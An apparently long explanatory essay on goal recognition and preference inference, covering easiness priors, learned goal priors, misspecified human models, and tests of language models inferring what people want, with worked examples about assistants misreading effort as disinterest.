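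The biggest obstacle to applying the laboratory results outside the laboratory may be that easy and hard options rarely offer equal rewards there. Inzlicht and colleagues note that experimenters vary effort and reward separately, while in everyday life more effort usually brings more reward, as when a hard exam leads to a better qualification. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* argues that people weigh effort against its benefits, and that the evidence does not show them to be inherently lazy. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film put little effort into the decision when all the options were attractive, and more when finding a good one mattered. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, in *Effort paradox redux*, still describe effort as something people typically avoid but also value and pursue.

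### What car journeys show

Travel records show which goals people pursue when no experimenter has chosen the options. In *Predestination*, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) describe a program that predicts where a driver is going. They collected GPS data from 169 drivers, nearly all in the Seattle area, who made 7,335 trips averaging 14.4 minutes.

Some of the researchers' decisions affect that average. They discarded trips shorter than a kilometre, and trips that never exceeded 25 miles an hour, to exclude walking and cycling. This removed some of the easiest errands. They also treated a five-minute stop as the end of a trip, so a long drive with a break for petrol could count as two shorter ones.

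The program divides the region into 1,600 squares, each a kilometre across, and calculates the probability that the driver will stop in each. For each square, it uses the driver's past destinations, the type of land, and how efficient the route so far would be for someone going there. It also compares how long the drive there would take with the trip times in a US survey of about 66,000 households.

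Krumm and Horvitz call the trip-time term a likelihood. But it comes from survey data on how long trips take, which are available before a driver sets out, so it works much like an easiness prior. It does not have to fall steadily with distance, because it follows whatever pattern the survey shows.

Frequent short trips do not show that people choose the nearer of two places. Someone who drives 14 minutes to work does not go there each morning because the office is closer than the beach, and may have chosen a home near the office years ago. The reason makes no difference for a program that only needs to guess the destination. If people go to nearby places more often, the program should rate those places as more likely.

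Turning trip times into a prior for each place requires adjusting for the greater number of places farther away. Suppose that equal numbers of trips take 5 to 10 minutes and 15 to 20 minutes, and that drivers travel at the same speed in every direction. The outer ring has 2.3 times the area of the inner one. If possible destinations are equally dense in both, a given place in the inner ring is 2.3 times as likely to be the destination as one in the outer ring. If the only candidates are one place in each ring, the nearer should get a prior probability of 70%.

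Krumm and Horvitz's formula gives each square the survey's figure for its driving time without dividing by the number of squares that share that time, so it favours distant squares too much. An error in the other direction may partly offset this. The driver's past destinations already reflect how far that driver usually goes, so also multiplying by the trip-time term can count nearness twice.

The program's largest source of personal information is the record of where a driver has stopped before. A prior that uses only this record gives every new place a probability of zero, so the researchers combine three sources:

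P(place) = (1 − α − β) × past destinations + α × nearby places + β × land type

"Nearby" here means close to somewhere the driver has already stopped, not close to the start of the trip. The land-type term makes commercial and residential areas more likely than lakes. α and β are the shares of probability set aside for new places. Both tend to fall over the 14 days of recording, as the data include more of the driver's regular destinations.

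Krumm and Horvitz tested the program on 3,667 trips. Halfway through a trip, the median distance between the predicted and true destinations was 3 kilometres when the program used only data from earlier days, and 2 kilometres when it used the driver's full record apart from the trip it was predicting. A prediction from past destinations alone was about 5 kilometres out. It ignored both the driver's route and the trip time, so the comparison does not show how much the trip-time term helped.

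### Learning a prior for each person

Zhang draws the same distinction between observers and actors in the thesis on the Sokoban experiment. The easiness prior represents an observer's belief that actors prefer easy goals, while real actors differ in their preferences. Zhang gives the example of a smart-home assistant that sees a resident turn off a light. One resident wants to save energy, but another likes a dim room and would be annoyed if the assistant switched off other appliances too. Zhang proposes building a profile of each resident and correcting it with their feedback.

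The simplest way to learn such a profile is to count. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, start with a uniform prior and run a goal recognition program on many episodes of an actor's behaviour. After each episode, they check the program's answer against the true goal. If the true goal is among the program's top choices, every goal tied for first gets one added to its count, C(g). The new prior is

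P(g) = (k + C(g)) / (k × number of goals + total of all counts)

The constant k keeps a goal the actor has not yet pursued from getting a probability of zero. With two goals and k = 1, an actor who has gone to the library 14 times and the canteen 6 times gets a prior of 15/22, or 68%, for the library.

The researchers tested this on software-generated plans. In one set of tests, the simulated actor pursued a favourite goal half the time and other goals less often. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

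| Problem | Proportion of actions visible | Uniform prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10% | 22% | 44% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 39% | 84% |
| Stacking blocks | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Delivering packages | 10% | 62% | 80% |
| Crossing a grid | 10% | 71% | 73% |

The learned prior usually helped most when the program had seen few actions. The drop from 100% to 66% probably comes partly from the scoring. With a uniform prior, the program left an average of 1.5 goals tied for first and got full credit if the true goal was one of them. The learned prior broke the ties, sometimes in favour of the wrong goal.

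The counting method ignores every episode in which the program fails to recognise the goal, so it gives too low a prior to goals that are hard to recognise. With 10% of the actions visible in the block problems, the learned prior for the goal with the largest error was off by an average of 32 percentage points. Since the method can only be used when the true goals are known, counting them directly would avoid this bias.

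### Starting with ease and learning from the person

A program that has just met someone has nothing to count, so it needs a starting assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, represent the actor's tendency to choose each goal as a set of unknown probabilities. Their starting belief about those probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which works as if the observer had already seen the actor choose each goal a certain number of times. If α(g) is the starting count for goal g, and n(g) is the number of times the observer has since seen the actor choose it, then

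P(next goal is g) = (α(g) + n(g)) / (total of all α + total of all n)

Gusmão's formula has the same form, with every starting count equal to k. Unequal starting counts could represent an easiness prior. For example, counts of 3 for an easy goal and 1 for a hard one give the easy goal a 75% probability. If the actor then chooses the hard goal eight times in a row, the hard goal's probability rises from 25% to 75%. Starting counts of 30 and 10 also give the easy goal 75% but represent more confidence, so the same eight choices would raise the hard goal's probability to only 38%.

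The observer can therefore expect strangers to pursue easy goals, then gradually rely on each person's past choices instead. This works best if each goal stays about as hard as it was, because how often someone chose a goal depends on how easy it was as well as how much they liked it.

In Zhi-Xuan's model, difficulty affects an actor's choice of goal only if it makes the goal unreachable. If an actor chooses the canteen 70% of the time, the library 20% and a bookshop 10%, and the canteen is locked, the model removes the canteen and raises the library to 67% and the bookshop to 33%. A long walk to the library would not change its probability. The model also learns how efficiently each actor moves, so it can adjust to someone who wanders.

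The researchers tested the model on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animations in which an actor behaves the same way eight times and then does something expected or unexpected. The model has to judge which of two endings is more plausible. The table compares the model with the best of three neural networks on each task.

| What the program has to expect | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Best neural network |
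|---|---|---|
| An actor will choose the object it chose before | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| Different actors have different preferences | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| An actor will choose an object it can reach over one it cannot | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| An actor will move efficiently | 96.0% | 88.8% |

On the first two tasks, even the best neural network did no better than guessing, while the model learned an actor's preference from eight examples. But the benchmark's right answers are based on what infants expect, and its actors are animated shapes. A high score is therefore evidence that the model resembles human observers, but it cannot show how well the model would predict real people.

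### Actors with their own routes

An observer who has learned someone's favourite goals can still fail to infer the current one if it misreads how that person moves. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop take the same time, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work. An observer who expects only efficient movement cannot tell, because going east first is also an efficient way to reach the shop.

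GRAIL trains a separate model of behaviour for each goal, using examples of how an actor moves towards that goal. It then checks which model best predicts a new set of observed actions. The researchers tested it on a simulated version of the park example, a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. They compared three versions of GRAIL with GRAQL, a program that learns efficient routes by trial and error.

All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly after seeing the first 20% to 40% of a path. At that stage, GRAQL had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, of about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect. GRAIL's result is less impressive because the simulated actor always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so anyone who knew this habit could identify the goal from the first move.

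In other tests, the actor made unnecessary turns before each action and had six possible goals. GRAIL's versions scored 0.42 to 0.47 after 10% of the path, compared with 0.31 for GRAQL, and 0.77 to 0.84 after 30%, compared with 0.57. But when the actor moved efficiently and had only two possible goals, GRAQL scored higher after 10% of the path, at 0.80 compared with 0.66 to 0.73. Assuming efficiency can therefore still help when the actor is efficient and there is little of its path to observe.

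All the actors were simulated, and the researchers designed their habits. GRAIL also learns the likelihood of actions given each goal but no goal prior, so it picks the goal whose model fits the actions best, without considering how often the actor pursues that goal. Adding a learned goal prior would require turning its scores into reliable probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues leave better-calibrated scores to future work.

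The two kinds of learning depend on each other when a program has to infer the goals it counts. Suppose it counts some trips to work as trips to the shop because it has no information about the park route. Those extra trips raise the prior for the shop, which makes the same mistake more likely the next time the person sets off east.

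## What the prior does in AI systems that learn preferences

Mistaking a trip to work for a trip to the shop does little harm in a program that only labels goals, but an assistant that acts on the mistake may order unwanted groceries. If the assistant also stores the inferred goal, the mistake can affect its behaviour for months.

Researchers often describe an assistant's task as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has to learn this from what the person says and does. It can give each possible goal a probability and choose the action that will help most on average.

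### Acting on an uncertain goal

A man who opens his laptop may want to answer an invitation, which is easy, or finish his tax return, which is hard. His AI assistant gives the invitation a probability of 0.75 and the tax return 0.25. It can draft a reply, which would save him 1 minute, or gather his tax documents, which would save him 30.

An assistant that acts on the most likely goal drafts the reply. An assistant that weighs expected benefit gathers the documents, because doing so has an expected benefit of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 minutes for drafting the reply. Gathering the documents remains the better choice as long as the probability that the goal is the tax return is above 1 in 31, or about 3%.

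A mild preference for easy goals therefore does little damage here, but a steep one is harmful. When β is 1, an exponential prior gives the tax return a probability below 3% if it takes just 3.5 more units of effort than the reply.

Help often saves more effort on harder goals. If it always saves half the effort, the expected saving for goal g is P(g) × C(g) / 2, where C(g) is the effort g takes. Under the reciprocal prior, P(g) is proportional to 1/C(g), so every goal offers the same expected saving. Zhang's prior falls less steeply as effort rises, so an assistant that maximizes expected saving would help with the hardest goal on the list. With an exponential prior and β = 1, it would help with the easiest, provided that every goal takes at least one unit of effort.

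Unwanted help also wastes the man's time, because he has to close the documents and find his place again. The assistant could avoid this by asking what he is doing. The table gives the expected minutes saved if a question takes him one minute and he answers truthfully.

| Minutes lost to unwanted help | Draft the reply | Gather the documents | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 0 |
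| 4 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 7.25 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.25 | −1.5 | 7.25 | 0 |

Asking becomes the best option once unwanted help costs more than 20 seconds.

A steep prior removes the assistant's reason to ask. If the tax return takes ten more units of effort than the reply, the exponential prior gives it a probability of about 0.005%. The assistant estimates that a question would save about a thousandth of a minute, so it drafts the reply without asking. If the man actually wants to work on his taxes on a quarter of evenings and unwanted help takes up 4 minutes, this assistant wastes an average of 15 seconds of his time per evening, when asking would have saved him an average of more than seven minutes.

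### What an easiness prior offers an assistant

An easiness prior can produce correct guesses sooner. In the corridor with the canteen five steps to the left and the library fifteen to the right, one step to the left makes the canteen 88% likely to be the goal under a uniform prior and 96% likely under the reciprocal prior. An assistant that waits until it is 95% sure can therefore help a canteen-goer one step earlier, but it helps a library-goer one step later. If three people in four are going to the canteen, help comes earlier on average.

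The prior benefits people with easy goals, who usually need the least help. Its defenders can reply that small savings of effort add up when they are frequent and mistakes do little harm. A phone keyboard that completes common words saves very little effort each time, but it may do so hundreds of times a day, and the user can ignore a wrong suggestion. The prior suits that kind of help better than help with the tax return.

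A prior that favours easy goals may also lead to guesses that people find natural. Zhang and colleagues' participants leaned towards easier goals before they saw any actions, so a user might understand why an assistant had offered her the canteen menu. But because those participants were guessing someone else's goal and the user knows her own, she can tell that a guess is wrong even when it would seem reasonable to a bystander.

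The prior can also limit the probability given to far-fetched goals. Someone who takes a mug from a cupboard could be making tea or collecting every mug in the building for a charity sale. Suppose an assistant considers three ordinary goals, each 5 steps away, and 1,000 elaborate ones, each 100 steps away, and the first action fits them all equally well. A uniform prior gives the three ordinary goals a combined probability of 0.3%. The reciprocal prior raises that only to 6%, while an exponential prior with β = 0.1 raises it to 98%.

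Only a steep prior would sufficiently discount far-fetched goals, and steep priors stop an assistant from helping with hard goals. The time a goal takes is also a poor sign that it is far-fetched. Writing a doctoral thesis takes far longer than collecting mugs, but it is a likely goal for someone in a university library. A prior based on how often people pursue each goal would distinguish long goals from far-fetched ones.

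### Mistaking hard for unwanted

The main objection to an easiness prior concerns what the assistant concludes when someone doesn't pursue a goal. Suppose an evening class meets on the second floor of a building without a lift. Getting there takes most people 1 unit of effort, but it takes a woman who uses a wheelchair 10. She values the class at either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and she stays at home.

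With the numbers from the earlier example of refused obstacles, the probability that she values the class highly falls only from 50% to 47% if the assistant knows that her cost of attending is 10. If it assumes the usual cost of 1, the probability falls to 0.3%. The assistant may then stop telling her about the class, even after the organisers move it to the ground floor.

This error is small for people who face about average difficulty in pursuing a goal, and largest for those who face unusually great difficulty, such as people with disabilities, little money or no free evenings. These people could also gain the most from an assistant that makes things easier.

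Defenders of the prior can fairly reply that an easiness prior based on how hard it was for the woman to attend would have predicted that she would stay at home, so her absence would be no reason to think she disliked the class. A system that ignored effort and counted her choices would do worse, because it would treat every goal she didn't pursue as one she didn't want. The error comes from misjudging how hard goals are for her and from treating goals as preferences, and a uniform prior prevents neither mistake.

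That reply works for P(g), but P(g) alone cannot represent that she would like to go. The published easiness formulas also measure effort by path length, which is the same for everyone who starts from the same place. The problem would be worse if a designer applied the prior to rewards instead of goals, because the assistant would then assume from the start that people value hard-to-get things less.

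Assistants can also make convenient goals look more valuable than they are. A man likes playing the piano slightly more than watching television, by 1 unit of reward, but the piano takes 1 unit more effort. With β at 1, he chooses each on half his evenings. His assistant expects the easier goal, so it starts finding programmes for him, which makes television 1 unit easier. He now watches it on 73% of evenings. When the assistant makes television another unit easier, he watches it on 88%. His history makes it look as if he strongly prefers television, although he would choose the piano 73% of the time if the two were equally easy.

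He chose freely, and the assistant saved him real effort. Avoiding effort is part of what he wants, and he may be better off with television tonight. But the assistant can also change how much effort each option takes. It could have set out his sheet music instead, but to determine whether that was worth doing, it had to predict what he would choose once the piano was easier.

Failed attempts raise a similar problem, because people fail more often at hard goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that 18-month-old infants offer to help adults whose plans have failed. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the same approach to agents who make mistakes about the goal itself, such as confusing it with a similar one. An assistant with this kind of model can still treat a hard goal as likely after the person has failed to reach it.

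### Options the person did not have

The mistake about the woman who misses the evening class is an example of a more general error, which is being wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this error in robots. It gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

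More observations can make this error worse. Suppose options A and B each have a reward of 2 or 8, with equal probability, and the robot believes that both cost 1. When the person picks A, the robot's estimate of the probability that B's reward is 8 falls from 50% to 25%, and after she has picked A three times, it is 10%. If B was never available to her, her choices are not evidence about B's reward, and the estimate should still be 50%.

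Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot how to cross a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred how she felt about lava and journey length. The researchers varied the routes open to her and the routes the robot believed were open. The table gives the average regret over 24 cases of each type. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong routes.

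| Routes the robot assumed | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases. In one example, the person had only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long journey through as much lava as possible.

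In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The best route avoided the lava and never reached that square. The robot assumed she had considered this route and rejected it, and the regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options, and check its list with the person. A longer list makes the worst errors less likely, but it does not help with the peanuts or the evening class, where the assistant mistakenly includes an option the person didn't have.

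A model that accounts for how hard each option is can handle these cases without a separate list for each person. An option's weight falls towards zero as it gets harder, so an unreachable option drops out and an exhausting one still counts a little. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* tests a related ability with a restaurant task. Some restaurants are closed, and the observer has to infer which food a diner prefers while accounting for what she knows about the closures.

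### Preferences in the state of a room

Assistants can infer the preferences of people they have never seen act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been walking round it.

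Their algorithm considers all the ways the person could have behaved before the robot arrived:

P(state | reward) = Σ P(path | reward)

The sum runs over every path that ends in the state the robot finds. The algorithm then looks for the reward function that makes this state most probable.

The researchers tested it in five small simulated environments. In one, Alice told a robot to go to a door and forgot to mention the vase in the way. The robot inferred that she wanted the vase intact and went round it. In another, the robot had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more.

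The method can also mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of interest. In the apple example, the robot has to assume how long Alice had been there. If it assumes 100 time steps when she had far fewer, it concludes that she did not care much about apples, since she could have picked many more in that time. This is the same error as assuming that the evening class is easy to reach. Overestimating the time did less harm to inferences about what to avoid, because the longer a vase is assumed to have survived, the stronger the evidence that someone was being careful.

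In the fifth environment, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She had never needed to avoid it, so the robot wrongly inferred that she did not care about it and broke it. When the researchers left the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and so it left the vase intact.

These environments were small, and the researchers told the robot how each one worked and which features might matter. The researchers suggest that when the preferences the robot infers conflict with its instructions, it could tell Alice and ask what she wants.

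### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why an assistant cannot work out both what people want and how effort affects their choices by looking for the simplest account of their behaviour. The paper divides behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

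Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman always goes to the canteen. She may like the canteen and plan well, or she may have no preferences and go there automatically. She may even hate the canteen and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Reversing both the planner and the reward doesn't change her behaviour, just as multiplying each of two numbers by −1 doesn't change their product.

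A preference for simple explanations does not remove the absurd ones. Any account that fits the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce all of it. An account that lists her behaviour and adds "she wants nothing" contains little more than that, so it is among the shortest possible. An account in which she wants the opposite of what she does want is about as short as the true one. Watching her in more situations does not necessarily help, because the absurd accounts can fit the new behaviour too.

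Armstrong and Mindermann call parts of their argument semi-formal, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. It also applies only to an observer who has nothing to go on but behaviour and a preference for simplicity. People interpret each other reasonably well, and they take this as evidence that people share assumptions about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system needs them too.

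One of those assumptions could be that people dislike effort, and a simplicity prior cannot replace it. Once the observer assumes that the woman plans sensibly and dislikes walking, it can watch what she does when the distances change and learn whether she goes to the canteen for the food or because it is near. Without such assumptions, her new choices would be as ambiguous as the old ones.

### How wrong the model of a person can be

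Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person's decisions go wrong with robots that assume the person is Boltzmann-rational. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrational behaviour itself. In one example, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one farther away. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one.

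In this example, the model treats convenience as value even though it has no easiness prior. The error comes from the likelihood, which assumes that she considered the distant reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic result is a proof that, when actions are continuous, a model can be almost exactly right about a person and still infer a completely wrong reward. But the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions at exactly the actions the robot sees.

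Under an extra assumption, they also proved a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c is larger when the observed actions distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

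They then ran simulations in which a person could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or take a longer, riskier route to a goal worth more. The robot had to infer how much the goal was worth. The more short-sighted the simulated person was, the more strongly she preferred the waypoint and the larger the robot's error became. Still, small errors in the robot's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same pattern in data from 10 people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model came closer to how these people played.

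Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the error in the inferred reward passes a given limit, and found that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

The two groups differ partly in how much they try to infer. Hong and colleagues assume that one answer fits the data best, and in their experiments they infer one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate analyse reward functions much more generally, so the answer can go wrong in more ways. An assistant that only needs to know how much someone values a particular evening class is closer to Hong's case, while one that has to learn everything a person cares about is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

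The purpose of the inference matters too. In a later overview, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a system that only imitates someone can use an incorrect reward function if it helps to reproduce the behaviour, but a system that has to understand what the person wants can't. Hong and colleagues add that in some new environments, a small error in the reward can have a large effect on behaviour. An assistant that makes some goals easier creates a new environment.

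*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the model of the person. Researchers can add details by hand, such as short-sightedness, or have the system learn from data how people behave. More recent work has tried having a language model write a model of the person to fit each new situation.

### How language models attribute goals

Many assistants now use language models, which have no explicit goal prior for a designer to set. If such a model tends to infer easy goals, the tendency comes from its training, and researchers can find it only by testing the model.

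In 2023, GPT-4 chose the silver trophy as Alice's goal after she had walked past it. This was an early hint that GPT-4 expected people to pursue easy goals, but it was not proof, because GPT-4 had other weaknesses in the same study. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between its answers and people's when keys opened only doors of a different colour.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave later models pictures as well as text. In one task, the models saw an astronaut cross different terrains, sometimes collecting packages, and estimated how hard each terrain was to cross and how much each package was worth. In other tasks, they saw a player collect keys in a maze and judged which of four gems the player wanted. The researchers also tested their own system, LIRAS, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the pictures and text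 into a computer model of the situation and an inverse planner does the inference. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements.

| Judgement | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each terrain | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Value of each package | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Player's gem, each key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
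| Player's gem, keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, gave estimates of the costs that were close to people's, but its estimates of the rewards were much worse. An assistant with this weakness could recognise that a path was difficult but misjudge how much someone wanted what was at the end of it. LIRAS estimated both well, although it started with a uniform prior over goals, costs and rewards.

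In one maze, the player walked past some nearby blue keys towards one farther away. When each key opened only one door, people thought the player probably wanted gem B, while o3 rated gems A and B about equally. When keys were reusable, the distant key could open both doors on the way to gem A. People then rated A and B about equally, but o3 chose B. Its answer moved in the opposite direction from people's, which suggests that it had trouble with the rules or the picture rather than a steady preference for easy goals.

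The 2026 tests cover newer models and many more problems. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B, on four standard types of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, a list of possible goals and some of the actor's actions, then scored every goal. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it.

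They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method ranks goals by the proportion of their landmarks that the actor has completed.

| Actions visible | Landmark method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 44% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 69% | 36% | 45% | 77% |
| 100% | 99% | 45% | 79% | 97% |

GPT-4o did no better with the complete plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4 improved only once most of the actions were visible. GPT-OSS nearly matched the landmark method with the complete plan, while Qwen often gave no usable answer and reached only 25%. The scores with few actions visible overstate how well the models identified the goal, because the models often named several goals as equally likely. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS ranked an average of 4.9 goals first, compared with 1.3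 for the landmark method.

GPT-OSS, a small model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, probably because GPT-OSS did more reasoning. It generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated only about 1,200. The required format also put the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason first had to score the goals immediately. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o would do better if it could explain its reasoning before scoring the goals. Companies have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

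Gusmão and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's flat results as a sign that it relies on prior knowledge and fails to take in new evidence. That prior may not be about how easy a goal is. GPT-4o tended to favour whichever goal was listed first, and the researchers did not check whether the models' wrong answers were easier goals than the right ones.

The landmark method favors easy goals. If the actor has completed one landmark, a goal with two landmarks scores 50% and a goal with ten scores 10%.

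Researchers could test whether a language model favours easy goals by describing two goals at different distances from a person, leaving out the person's actions, and asking which goal the person is pursuing. They could then swap the distances and the order in which the goals are listed. The model favours easy goals if it keeps picking the nearer one, but not if it keeps picking the first one listed or a particular object, such as a gold trophy.

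### Separate costs, learned priors and questions

An assistant can avoid much of the damage by estimating costs and rewards separately, even if it knows neither exactly. Suppose the assistant in the evening-class example gives a 50% probability to the woman's cost of getting there being 1 and 50% to it being 10. When she stays at home, the probability that she values the class highly falls to 41%, compared with 0.3% for the assistant that was sure the cost was 1. The probability that the class is hard for her to reach rises to 87%, which gives the assistant a good reason to look into the stairs.

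This depends on starting with a reasonable range of possible costs. If the designer never considered that the class could cost anyone 10, the assistant would have to attribute her absence to a lack of interest.

An assistant can also learn its goal prior from the goals each person pursues. This prior helps the assistant guess what the person is doing now, but it partly reflects how convenient each goal is, as the man's television habit shows. The assistant should therefore store the prior separately from its estimates of what the person values, and update the prior when its own actions make a goal easier or harder.

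The remaining option is to ask, and the question should match what the assistant needs to know. "Are you working on your taxes?" identifies the man's present goal. "Did you see the cheaper packet?" checks which options the shopper had. "Would you come if the class were on the ground floor?" asks about a preference that the woman's behaviour could not show. The last answer stays useful longer because it still applies once the obstacle is gone.

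Answers are behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. The assistant has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want and can predict what they would do if it were easier. People sometimes get this wrong, and the woman may find that she does not enjoy the class. Even so, her answer is better evidence than her absence, because the stairs would have kept her at home whether or not she wanted to go.
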